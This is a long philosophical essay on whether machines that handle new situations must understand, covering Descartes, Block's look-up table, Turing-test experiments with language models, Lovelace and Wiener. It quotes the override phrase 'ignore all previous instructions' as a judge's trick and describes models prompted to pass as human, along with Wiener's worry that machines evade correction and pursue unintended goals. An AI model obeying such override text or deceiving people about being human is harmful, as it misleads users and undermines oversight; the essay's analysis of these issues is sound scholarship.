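# Does unscripted novelty require understanding? The old arguments and the learned systems that tested them

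## The argument from novelty to understanding, and how learned systems work

Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century that a machine could not act well in situations nobody had prepared it for unless it had a real mind. René Descartes applied the idea to conversation, Ada Lovelace doubted that a machine could originate anything, and Hubert Dreyfus thought that skilled action depends on having a body and caring how things turn out. The ability in dispute, unscripted novelty, is appropriate behaviour in a situation that the system has not met before and that nobody wrote a rule for. For most of this history no machine was good enough to test the arguments. Programs that learn from data now hold conversations, play games, write software and prove new theorems, so we can compare the predictions with what has happened.

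Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, report a small, unusually clean test. They trained a language model, a neural network that predicts text, only on text from before 1931. They then gave it problems from HumanEval, a test of programming in Python, a language that dates from 1991. In one problem, which Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) highlights, the model received a function that encodes messages with a rotation cipher, shifting each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It had to write the function that decodes them, and did so correctly. Nobody writing before 1931 could have anticipated the request, since there were no digital computers to program.

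The model may have learned the general idea of undoing an operation and applied it in a notation it had met a few lines earlier. But it could also have copied the encoder and subtracted where the encoder adds. The prompt held several worked Python examples, and the researchers measured how often a model got a problem right at least once in 100 attempts, so the answer could have been a lucky edit. Rotation ciphers are also ancient, and the model may have learned about them from old books. Counting the failed attempts would help tell these explanations apart, as would testing more pairs of functions that undo each other, some of them with misleading names.

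### The argument in steps

The general argument from novelty to understanding runs as follows.

1. A machine that only carries out prepared responses acts well only where somebody prepared a response.
2. Conversation, research and everyday life throw up more situations than anyone could prepare for.
3. So a machine that acts well across all of them must have something besides prepared responses.
4. Only understanding could be that something.
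5. So a machine that acts well across all of them understands, and a machine without understanding will sooner or later fail.

A standard objection to this reasoning is the giant look-up table. Ned Block imagined a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that holds an intelligent conversation by finding each input in a database of all possible exchanges and returning the stored reply. Such a table could never exist, because even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, a hundred-word exchange would have 10^100 versions, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Language models are not tables of this kind. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the models produce text absent from their training data and have a limited capacity to memorize.

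In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin replied that the size of the table doesn't matter. He argued that once we grant that an unintelligent system could in principle produce the behaviour, how large it has to be is an open question, and he thinks language models have shown that it can be fairly small. Maudlin, who denies that the models are intelligent, is attacking step 4, which assumes that the only alternatives are a script and a mind. A learned system's behaviour comes from numbers adjusted on data or by reward, so it has no script in the ordinary sense, and people disagree about whether what it has instead amounts to understanding.

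### Three claims

The strong reading of the argument, the necessity claim, holds that nothing without understanding can produce open-ended unscripted novelty. Sceptics often add a second premise, that language models do not understand. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the resulting prediction as the view that models which merely recombine patterns "must fail on truly new problems". If a model succeeds on such problems, at least one premise is false, but the success does not show which. A defender of the necessity claim can conclude that the model understands, while Maudlin would conclude that understanding was never needed. The success counts against the necessity claim only if there are independent grounds, such as an inspection of the model's workings, for saying that it lacks understanding.

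The evidence claim is weaker. It says that unscripted novelty is good evidence of understanding, though not proof. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks rely on it in the 2026 *Nature* comment that Daily Nous and Johnson both discuss: we do not look inside other people's heads to verify understanding, they write, but infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving. How much a success should move us depends on a ratio:

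odds of understanding after the success = odds before × P(success given understanding) ÷ P(success given no understanding)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system with understanding would solve a problem 90% of the time and a system without it 30% of the time. A success then triples the odds that the system understands. If the problem and its solution were in the training data, a system without understanding might succeed 85% of the time, and a success would be almost no evidence of understanding. So the evidence claim weakens whenever researchers find a way to get the same answers without understanding. In Maudlin's example, a quick look in a grocery store is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not for a shopper who knows that many people have been making imitation apples. Chen and colleagues would say that the same standard should apply to humans and machines.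 Maudlin replies that knowing how a thing came about is part of the evidence.

The values claim is that open-ended competence requires, or reveals, real concerns or good values. A counterexample to the claim that competence requires concerns would be a system that copes with new situations although nothing matters to it. Here too, we would need an independent way to tell that nothing matters to the system. The claim that competence reveals good values is easier to test, because it fails if a system skilfully handles new situations while pursuing a goal its developers did not intend.

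### Three senses of understanding

People who ask whether a machine understands may mean any of three things. The first is reliable use of a concept, which means applying it correctly across tasks. The second is an internal model of what the words are about, a structure that mirrors the relations among the things described and helps produce the answers. The third is conscious grasp, which means there is something it is like for the subject to get the point.

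The word "red" shows how they separate. A shop till that reads barcodes can print "red" on every receipt for red paint and never make a mistake, though nothing in it relates red to any other colour. That is reliable use, of a very narrow kind. People blind from birth have far more. According to the *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts, many of them can tell that red is closer to orange than to green, know that colours form a circle, and reason about causes involving colour. In an experiment that *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* cites, blind and sighted adults gave virtually indistinguishable judgments about which visual words, "sparkle" and "glimpse" among them, resemble each other in meaning. They have the use of the words and a model of the domain, and they lack the experience of seeing red. (They are of course conscious, and grasp colour in other ways.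 What the example pulls apart is knowledge of colour and the visual experience of it.)

The second sense can be tested in machines. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or any picture of the board. A small separate program, called a probe, could tell from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. That shows only that the network contains the information. Later researchers altered the internal record of a square, and the network's next moves changed to suit the altered board, which is better evidence that the network uses the information. However, Millière and Buckner report further work suggesting that Othello-GPT relies on many local and sometimes conflicting rules of thumb rather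 than a single consistent model of the game, so an internal model can be partial.

Much public disagreement arises because people switch between these senses of "understanding". In the CBS News interview *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave GPT-4 a riddle about which rooms to repaint if yellow paint fades to white within a year. The model gave a sensible plan and added a warning that Hinton had not thought of, and he concluded that it "definitely understands". He also said that such systems were probably not conscious yet. The two claims are consistent if he meant understanding as use or as an internal model, and a critic who replies that the machine feels nothing is then using a different sense of the word.

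### Refuted, vindicated, reframed

Once someone builds a machine that can attempt a task, an argument that predicted failure at that task can be refuted, vindicated or reframed. It is refuted if the predicted failure did not occur. It is vindicated if the failure occurred for the reason the argument gave. A robot that falls over because of a weak motor, for example, does not support a theory about minds. The argument is reframed if it survives only as a claim about something other than performance, such as consciousness.

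Reframing an argument can be honest. Maudlin's look-up table is a point about what outputs can prove, and it never implied that machines would perform badly. Reframing is suspicious when the argument began as a forecast and its defenders said only after the forecast failed that performance had never been the issue. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro describes how people concede that the machine did the task but reclassify what it did as imitation, in such a way that no evidence could change their verdict. He proposes that sceptics name a test result that would change their minds. Someone must be able to run the test, the result must count equally for a human or an animal, and the sceptic must specify it before the results come in.

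Gilestro wisely restricts his argument to intelligence and leaves consciousness aside, since there is no agreed test for it. Within that limit, the demand seems fair. If no performance could count against an argument, it makes no prediction about performance, so its defenders can't cite a machine's blunders as support either. Where an old argument contained both a prediction and a thesis about experience, the two should be judged separately.

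### How a learned system gets its behaviour

A programmer can write a cipher decoder that moves each letter back five places, continuing from "z" after passing "a". Every step the program takes comes from a line that a person wrote. With a learned system, people write the learning procedure, and the behaviour results from applying that procedure to data. Hinton compares this to designing the principle of evolution rather than designing an animal.

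The usual learned system is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output on. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs improve. A large language model has billions of weights, and engineers don't choose any of them by hand.

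Training starts with next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one. The training program feeds the network the beginning of a passage, say "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", and the network computes a probability for every token that might follow. The next token in the passage is "way". The program then computes a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the probability computed for the right token. If "way" got a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3, and if it got 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. To produce text, the finished network predicts a token, adds it to the passage, and predicts again from the longer passage.

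The resulting model is good at continuing documents and poor at following instructions. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as requests paired with good replies. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model produces outputs and the training program adjusts the weights to make highly scored outputs more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the score reflects people's preferences among answers, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the score comes from checking the result, for example whether code works or a mathematical answer is correct. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before the final answer, which has brought large gains in mathematics and programming.

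Training on prediction rewards a model for matching what people wrote, but training on checked results rewards any method that works, including unscripted ones that appear nowhere in the training text. The argument that a language model cannot reason because it only predicts the next word is therefore mistaken. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy. It ignores the later training, and it treats the objective a model was trained on as a full account of what the model does. Finding out what a trained model can do requires examining the model itself.

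### Training distribution and generalization

A system's training distribution is the range of situations its training examples came from. Generalization is how the system behaves on inputs that were not among those examples. Some of these inputs lie well inside the range, such as a request for another polite letter given to a model trained on millions of letters, and doing well on them is called interpolation. Others lie where training data is sparse or absent. Sceptics more careful than those who call language models parrots argue that the models interpolate well but become unreliable on this second kind of input.

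For most current models, nobody outside the developer can tell which tasks are new to the model, because the training text is vast and often secret. It may include the test questions or similar ones. The pre-1931 model is useful because its builders know that no Python went into training, and the only Python available to it was in the prompt.

Researchers can also deliberately leave a kind of sentence out of training and then test models on it. Millière and Buckner describe models whose training text always placed subject and verb side by side. The models still made the verb agree with its subject in new sentences where many words separated them. But in 2022 Yao and Koller found that standard language-model networks failed almost completely when test sentences nested phrases more deeply than the training sentences had. Wu and colleagues later traced much of the trouble to accidental features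 of the benchmark's notation, and performance improved significantly when they removed them. The notation was therefore at least partly responsible for a failure that had seemed to show that networks cannot learn rules.

### Two senses of novelty

Something can be new as a combination of known parts or as a new kind of idea. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) quotes a finer distinction by the philosopher Margaret Boden. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploratory creativity searches an existing space of possibilities, and transformational creativity changes the rules that define the space. The cipher decoder is combinational, as is most of what people ask of each other in a day, and Descartes' challenge about conversation requires only this kind of novelty.

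New combinations are easy to produce, since random typing will do it. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), expert writers judged expressions from human and machine texts. They judged about 91% of the quarter with the most novel word sequences not to be creative. That is why the definition of unscripted novelty includes the word "appropriate".

Producing new kinds of ideas is a much higher bar. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told Semafor in 2026 that true creativity would mean forming a concept that does not just extrapolate from what humans already know. His example is whether an AI system given only the evidence available to Einstein could rediscover relativity. Zahavy argued in *LLMs can't jump* (January 2026) that language models have mastered generalizing from data and are fast mastering formal proof, but lack a mechanism for inventing new explanatory hypotheses. Machine proofs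 of open mathematical problems appeared later that year, but they bear on his claim only to the extent that they contain new ideas and not just long deductions from old ones.

Hassabis's test is hard to run on an ordinary model because its training text is full of accounts of relativity. Levine and colleagues suggest using models trained only on text from before the discovery in question. They repeat Hassabis's question of whether a model whose training text ends in 1911 could reach general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

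## Descartes' conversation test and language models

In Part V of *A Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines built to look and move like people, and asked how anyone could tell them from real people. He believed that animals were machines and that most of what the human body does has a mechanical explanation, so he needed to say what mechanism could not explain. He proposed two tests, one of conversation and one of action.

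Descartes thought a machine could utter words, and could even ask what you want when you touch it in one place and cry out when you touch it in another. But he found it "not conceivable" that a machine would vary its words to answer meaningfully whatever anyone says to it, "as the dullest of men can do" (quoted in Chomsky, 2009, *Creative aspect of language use*).

The test of action is broader. Descartes allowed that a machine might do many things as well as people or better, but he held that it would fail at others and so reveal that it acted from the arrangement of its parts rather than from knowledge. He wrote that reason is a "universal instrument" that serves on every occasion, whereas a machine's parts need a particular arrangement for each action. He called it "morally impossible", which then meant impossible for practical purposes, for a machine to have enough arrangements for everything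 that happens in life. The argument therefore depends on how many arrangements a machine would need, and it would fail if one arrangement could serve many occasions.

### From Cordemoy to Chomsky

Géraud de Cordemoy, a follower of Descartes, made the conversation test more demanding in 1668, in a passage quoted by Carchidi (2024) in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*. Cordemoy would accept that another body had a mind like his if its conversation met four requirements. Its signs had to have no fixed connection with its condition or surroundings, agree with the signs he used for his own thoughts, and give him new ideas relevant to what he already had in mind. The conversation also had to stay coherent throughout a long exchange.

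The linguist Noam Chomsky revived the idea in *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966), calling it the creative aspect of language use. By "creative" he meant ordinary talk, not poetry. Carchidi describes such talk as having three properties. It is unbounded, since speakers can produce and understand endlessly many new sentences. It is also free of stimulus control, meaning that the surroundings may prompt a remark but do not determine it. Someone who sees rain start may mention the washing, or a funeral years ago, or say nothing. Finally, it is appropriate, meaning that listeners recognise the remark as fitting and might have said something similar themselves.

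All three properties have to occur together. The output of a program that strings words together at random is unbounded and free of stimulus control, but it is nonsense. A ticket machine's messages are always appropriate, but there are only a few, and the buttons determine which one appears.

In the 1930s, Alan Turing and other mathematicians removed part of Descartes' difficulty by showing that a finite device can generate an unlimited number of different outputs. Linguists could then study people's ability to form an unlimited number of sentences as a system of rules in the brain. But Chomsky still considered a speaker's choice of one fitting sentence over another a mystery, perhaps a permanent one.

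### The table that holds every conversation

Ned Block's look-up machine, described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), is in effect the machine that Descartes ruled out, one with a separate arrangement for every occasion. A very large team lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team answers as a particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it narrows the search to conversations that begin with all three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. The replies are sensible whatever the interrogator types, yet Block thought that the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever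 pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

The size of the list is easy to work out. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a conversation 1,000 words long has 10,000 possibilities in each of 1,000 positions:

10,000^1,000 = (10^4)^1,000 = 10^4,000

Most of these strings are gibberish, but the sensible ones would still far outnumber the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Block himself estimated 10^1,500 strings for an hour's conversation, and replied that his argument did not need the machine to be feasible. He was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, and one logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

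A real machine that converses this widely must therefore compress, producing its replies from something vastly smaller than a list of them by using the same parts on different occasions. LLaMa-3.1-405B, a language model from Meta, uses the same 405 billion weights, or about 4 × 10^11, in every conversation. Descartes thought no machine could have this kind of all-purpose arrangement.

Compression is not necessarily understanding. A pocket calculator can multiply any two eight-digit numbers, roughly 10^16 pairs, without storing the products. It replaces an enormous table, but it has no model of anything the numbers might count, let alone a conscious grasp of it. Block considered a similar repair to the definition of intelligence he was attacking. The repaired definition says that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. He answered that anyone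 who adds this condition has conceded his point, because the condition concerns what happens inside the machine.

Block also suspected that a simple hybrid, with a fairly small store of conversations and a set of tricks, might do as well as most people in a real test, because people often misread, ramble and get bored. So success in one short conversation is weak evidence even of compression. The argument from size applies only to a machine that can handle nearly anything an interrogator might type.

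### Experiments with Turing's imitation game

In the 1950 paper that also contains his answer to Lovelace, Turing described a game in which a man and a woman reply to an interrogator's typed questions and the man tries to pass for the woman. Turing put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing only predicted that interrogators in about the year 2000 would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. People often quote this prediction as a pass mark.

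Turing also had a different aim from Descartes, who wanted to detect a mind. Turing wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, reads the imitation game as a description of how people come to judge that something is intelligent, rather than a measurement of intelligence.

In early tests of language models, each judge talked to a single partner. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found that judges took the best version of GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games, but correctly identified humans in only 66%. A harder, three-party version of the test lets the judge compare a person and a machine directly.

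Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers for the harder version. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the human. Some models received a persona prompt telling them to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Others received only background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. The researchers also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picks out keywords and returns stock phrases, to check that interrogators were paying attention.

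Interrogators who could not tell the machine from the human would choose the machine half the time. The table shows how often they chose it. The last column comes from a later experiment in which 205 online workers had to converse for fifteen minutes. That experiment used GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had retired the older model.

| System | Undergraduates, 5 min | Online workers, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Online workers, 15 min |
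| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

The evidence is strongest for GPT-4.5, which beat the real people in both groups. LLaMa's 49 wins in 108 games against undergraduates could mean that the undergraduates were guessing, or that they had a modest ability to spot the machine. GPT-4.5's score of 73% implies that interrogators could detect a difference between it and people but drew the wrong conclusion from it. An interrogator who knew about the score could pick whichever witness seemed less human and be right about three times in four. Jones and Bergen reply that people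 also vary in how human they seem, and that some people would beat others at this game.

The scores are a poor guide to how well a system converses. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it can give fitting answers to questions for which ELIZA has only stock phrases. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI system. GPT-4o, without a persona, presumably sounded more like what they expected. It failed Turing's test even though it gave the kind of replies that Descartes thought no machine could give.

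Descartes' test requires a sensible reply to whatever anyone says, but most of these interrogators gave a lenient version of it, a few minutes of chat about easy subjects such as hobbies. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as random keystrokes, or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, a standard trick for derailing a language model. Few of them tried this, and those who did may have been better interrogators.

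The persona prompt is a further worry because it looks like a script. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* (2026), Bergen comments that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. In an independent experiment reported in *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own role prompt after giving it the same description of the game that human players received. The games were played in Finnish, without a time limit. The researchers had predicted that judges would identify the model, since Finnish is scarce in training text and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language.

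Of the 36 judges, 17 reached the right verdict, 16 reached the wrong one and 3 were undecided. With so few judges, the true ratio could be as high as two right verdicts for each wrong one, so the test may have missed a real difference. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but they were wrong more often than right when they relied on it. Segersven and Henttonen also cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

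Descartes' conversation test has failed as a prediction about performance. Language models vary their words and give fitting answers to most of what people say to them, which Descartes thought was inconceivable for a machine. Their lapses don't change this, because he set the standard at the dullest people, and such people also misunderstand questions and lose track of conversations.

Descartes' test of action has held up better than his conversation test. He thought machines would fail it because they would need a separate mechanism for each task, and he was wrong about that, since one set of weights can serve for conversation, programming and mathematics. But his prediction was that a machine will fail somewhere in "all the occurrences of life", which include nursing a patient and getting through a crowd, and a typed conversation can't test whether a machine can do those things.

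### Speaking without a prompt

Carchidi denies that language models use language in the way Descartes had in mind, though a follower of Descartes could take these results to show that the models have minds. On his reading, the test requires speech that is fitting without being controlled by a stimulus, and a language model produces text only when it receives an input. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, a 2026 manuscript that develops the argument, distinguishes productivity, the power to build new structures from given elements, from creativity, the free but fitting use of that power. It grants that models are highly productive, even when they produce new mathematics, but holds that their replies are appropriate only in the way a tool's output is, because developers have shaped them to suit human purposes.

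Cordemoy's wording supports this reading better than Descartes' does. Cordemoy wanted signs that were independent of the speaker's situation. Descartes mentioned declaring one's thoughts to others, but what he said no machine could do was reply to what somebody had just said, and a reply always has a prompt.

Many systems no longer wait for a message. An agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop, lets it use tools such as a web browser, and feeds the results back to it as further input. The manuscript discusses Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026 and gathered more than 120,000 posts within days, some of them about forming a union or founding a religion called Crustafarianism. It argues that every post still has an identifiable input behind it, because a person has to register each agent and direct it to post, and a timer, called a heartbeat, then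 prompts the agent at intervals.

That account of the causes is correct, but whether it helps Carchidi depends on what "stimulus-free" means. If it means acting when nobody has just issued a prompt, agents already do this. The heartbeat determines when the model runs but not what it writes, much as an alarm clock determines when a person gets up but not what they do that day. An engineer could even remove the timer and run the model continuously on its own output, since waiting for a message is a feature of the chat program around the model.

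"Stimulus-free" could also mean that the situation doesn't determine what the speaker says. In 1959 Chomsky complained that the behaviourist B. F. Skinner could not predict remarks from a speaker's surroundings, because he could identify the stimulus only after hearing the response. The manuscript holds that language models are different, since an input predictably yields an output. But this lets us predict only that some text will appear, not which text. The program usually draws each token at random from the network's probabilities, so the same prompt can bring several different replies, and nobody can work out a reply from the prompt without running the model. The manuscript rightly objects that randomness alone is not creativity, since a random remark need not fit the occasion, but a language model's remarks usually do fit.

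According to the manuscript, Chomsky himself uses the term to mean "uncaused". Language models plainly fail that standard, because an engineer with the weights, the input and the random numbers could in principle rerun the computation and get the same text. But no experiment has shown that human speech is uncaused. We have no complete causal account of it, though according to the manuscript one may yet be found.

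On this last reading, the argument survives only if reframed as a claim about free will, and it no longer predicts that models will fail at any task. The manuscript itself predicts that models will keep contributing to mathematics, and says that they would not be free even if they understood their own proofs.

A more testable version would concern purposes. People gave the Moltbook agents their task, and the talk of unions may just continue the kind of forum discussion in the training text. If an agent with no assigned task took up projects of its own, kept to them as its circumstances changed and adapted them sensibly, it would be harder to describe its conduct as serving somebody else's ends. A critic could always trace the projects to training, but we can trace a person's projects to their upbringing too, so the critic would have to say in advance what would count as the agent's own project.

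In a July 2026 commentary, other researchers reach the opposite conclusion from Carchidi. They call language models the first viable scientific models of the creative aspect of language use, because the models produce fluent language that suits the situation and provide concrete hypotheses about the mechanism. The hypotheses matter more than the fluency, since Block's table would also be fluent but would explain nothing.

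Researchers can test such hypotheses by changing something inside a network, as they did with Othello-GPT. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which erasing information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity made it worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. Choosing what to say to a grieving friend is far more complicated than verb agreement, but researchers can use the same method to study it.

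Carchidi objects that language models do not help explain how people use language creatively. He has a point about people, because they learn to talk from speech and from far fewer words than a language model needs. Calling the models "viable" is fair if it means that they supply hypotheses which experiments on people could reject. The models have already weakened one reason for calling this creativity a mystery, because they show that a mechanism can produce unbounded and fitting conversation.

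## Lovelace's objection, Turing's reply and AlphaGo

A machine could reply sensibly to anything people said and still never come up with anything of its own. Ada Lovelace raised this doubt in 1843 in *Notes by the Translator*, the seven notes she added to her translation of an article about the Analytical Engine. The Engine was a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. In Note G, Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of its powers, writing that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

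People usually stop quoting Lovelace there. She went on to write that the Engine can follow mathematical analysis but has "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths", and that its job is to help us use what we already know.

Lovelace denied that the Engine could reach a mathematical truth ahead of the people who instruct it, but she thought it could produce answers nobody already had. In Note F she worked out that three instruction cards, used repeatedly, could direct the 330 rounds of arithmetic needed to eliminate nine unknowns from ten equations, without anyone having to solve the equations first. She hoped the Engine would settle disputed figures in the theory of the Moon's motion, where published calculations of about 295 coefficients agreed exactly on only 101. She also thought it might compose elaborate music, if the relations between musical sounds could be put into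 a form it could work on.

"Originate" can be read in two ways. The first is that a machine will never produce a worthwhile result that its makers did not already have or know how to get. The second is that the people who built and instructed the machine deserve the credit for whatever it produces. If a machine found an important theorem that nobody had thought of, the first claim would be false, but people could still defend the second by tracing the theorem back to the program.

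### Surprise and the child machine

Turing (1950) quoted Lovelace's lines about originating and ordering but left out the one about analytical truths. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she was describing the machines of her day and had not ruled out machines that could learn. He added that the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital machine, including one that originates things, if such a machine is possible.

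He then considered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never "take us by surprise", and answered that machines surprised him all the time, largely because he calculated carelessly. This is a weak answer, because being surprised by the result of a careless calculation doesn't show that the machine had an idea. His explanation of the objection's appeal is much better. He said people assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. But a child can learn the rules of draughts in five minutes and have no idea which moves are good. If consequences are hard to work out, a machine that only works them out can still give its makers information they didn't have.

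Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, objects that surprise and origination differ. A rainbow can surprise us without originating anything, and a friend may prove an original theorem without surprising anyone who knows her. An example in Turing's own paper supports this distinction. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number, and he defied anyone to predict new replies from old ones. Outsiders could not predict the program's replies, even though it was not original.

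In a 1951 broadcast that Delacroix quotes, Turing was inclined to say that a machine had originated something if a program led it to do "something interesting which we had not anticipated". He therefore asked for more than surprise, but Delacroix's standard is stricter still. For her, originating something means grasping a community's shared expectations and challenging them while remaining intelligible to its members.

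Turing's other answer was to build a machine that learns. He suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it, partly with reward signals that make the preceding behaviour more likely and punishment signals that make it less likely. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". This bears directly on Lovelace's wording, because a teacher can know how to order the learning without knowing how to order the result. Turing also answered the claim about the source by asking who can be certain that their own original work did not simply grow from a seed that teaching had planted.

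### Wiener and Samuel on control

The mathematician Norbert Wiener related the objection to safety. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that a machine could outgrow some of its designers' limitations, which might make it dangerous as well as effective. He rejected both the claim that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it and the conclusion many drew from it, that a machine's makers could always step in and correct it.

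Wiener's main evidence was a program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM to play checkers, or draughts. It scored positions by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and mobility, and adjusted the weights based on past games. Samuel gave it the rules, a sense of direction and a list of possibly relevant factors, but he didn't know what weights they should have. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, he reported that such a program could learn in 8 or 10 hours to play better than the person who wrote it. Wiener saw originality both in the program's tactics and in the weights it settled on.

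Wiener gave two reasons for worry. A machine may act so fast that people understand what it is doing only after the damage is done. It may also pursue exactly the goal people gave it, even if they wanted something else. A bottle factory set to maximize production could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles, and a machine trained on a war game with badly chosen rules for victory could win under those rules even if the country were lost. Wiener had been saying this for years. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes a newspaper article that he drafted in 1949 and *The New York Times* never ran. In it, he predicted that machines would do what we ask and not what we ought to ask.

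Samuel replied in *Science* that September, in a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote. He argued that it has no will and, apart from the odd malfunction, puts out only what has been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from those intentions by rules the programmer specified. Four years later he told *Fortune* that his program beat him only because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years.

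Samuel's reply doesn't address most of Wiener's worry. The bottle factory's goal is entirely the owner's, and the machine can ruin him without having a will of its own. So Wiener could be right about the danger even if Samuel is right about where a machine's aims come from.

According to *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), Samuel also forecast that people's control over machines would grow along with their understanding, because he thought that instructing a machine to be intelligent takes a higher order of understanding than the machine itself will have. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". But learning machines were weak in 1981, so their good record up to then was poor evidence about strong ones.

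### The Lovelace Tests

In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci tried to turn the objection into a test. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, gives their definition. An artificial agent *a*, designed by a person *h*, passes if and only if:

- *a* produces an output *o*;
- *a* produced *o* through a process it can repeat, and not through a hardware fluke;
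- *h*, or someone with *h*'s knowledge and resources, cannot explain how *a* produced *o*.

The usual objection to the test is that no agent can pass it, because anyone able to build the agent could, with enough time, explain its output. Riedl thinks this holds even for learning systems, since the designer can work out what data led to the output.

Whether the complaint is right depends on what counts as an explanation. If replaying the arithmetic is enough, no computer program can pass the test. But if the designer has to explain, in terms a person can follow, why the system produced this output and not another, large neural networks pass every day, often with their mistakes. A network that labels a photograph of a bus as an ostrich, for reasons its designers can't find, would meet all three conditions. The test measures how opaque a system is to its makers, which matters for Wiener's worry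 but has little to do with originality.

Riedl's replacement does not require that the agent's designers be unable to explain its output. A human judge picks a type of artefact and a set of constraints. Riedl's example is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The agent passes if the judge accepts the result, and a referee can veto requests that would be unrealistic for an average person. To compare systems, each judge sets a series of challenges, starting with one constraint and adding another each time, until the agent fails. The agent's score is the average number of challenges it passed per judge. For example, an agent that passes 4, 7 and 10 challenges with three judges scores 7.

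According to Riedl, no story generator could pass the test in 2014. A current language model will write the story about the cat in a few seconds, but the judge came up with the odd combination. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023) make a similar point in *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* about poems on mathematical theories, where much of a reader's surprise is at the user's idea. Riedl's test measures well whether a system can cope with an unscripted request, but it can't show that the system originated the interesting part.

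Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, asked 46 master's students in Poland to distinguish pictures made by the image generator DALL-E 2 from pictures by human artists. Under some conditions they did no better than chance, and they rated the two kinds about equally for beauty. However, she took the DALL-E 2 pictures from those its developer, OpenAI, had posted online, so people had probably picked out the good ones beforehand. Passing for human work also doesn't show that a picture is original.

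### How AlphaGo found move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. There are around 10^170 possible positions, so AlphaGo could not examine them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, published that year by David Silver and colleagues, describes its design, which combined three components.

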